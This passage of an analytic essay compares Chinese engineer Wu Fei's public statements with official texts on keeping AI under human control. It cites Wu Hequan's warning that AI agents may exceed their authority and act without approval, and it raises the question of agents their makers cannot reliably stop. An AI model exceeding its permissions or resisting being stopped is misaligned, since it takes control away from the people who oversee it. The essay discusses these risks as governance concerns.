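The contrast is sharper on loss of control, because the official texts have become more explicit about it while no comparable statement from Wu Fei has appeared. Other engineers do discuss it. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering warns that AI agents may exceed their authority and act without approval. He wants people to widen agents' permissions gradually, record everything the agents do and make the final decisions themselves.

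Wu Fei's usual audience of students, teachers and parents might explain part of the gap. But Ren, who has served as Zhejiang University's Party secretary, was also writing about universities when he quoted Xi on human control, eleven days after Wu Fei's talk. Ren soon turns to academic honesty, students who let machines think for them, data security and fairness. Official accounts also vary in how much attention they give to human control. China National Radio's summary of version 3.0 covers testing, tracing and emergency response but doesn't mention loss of control.

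A statement from Wu Fei that AI must remain under human control would therefore show little more than that he accepts the official formula, as nearly everyone in his position does. To make his own view clear, he would have to say whether a company may sell a useful robot or agent that its makers cannot reliably stop, and who should have the power to forbid it. A recording of the October talk is the best place to look for an answer. Exhibitors at that event were showing a robot that learns its work by watching people, so the question could plausibly have come up.
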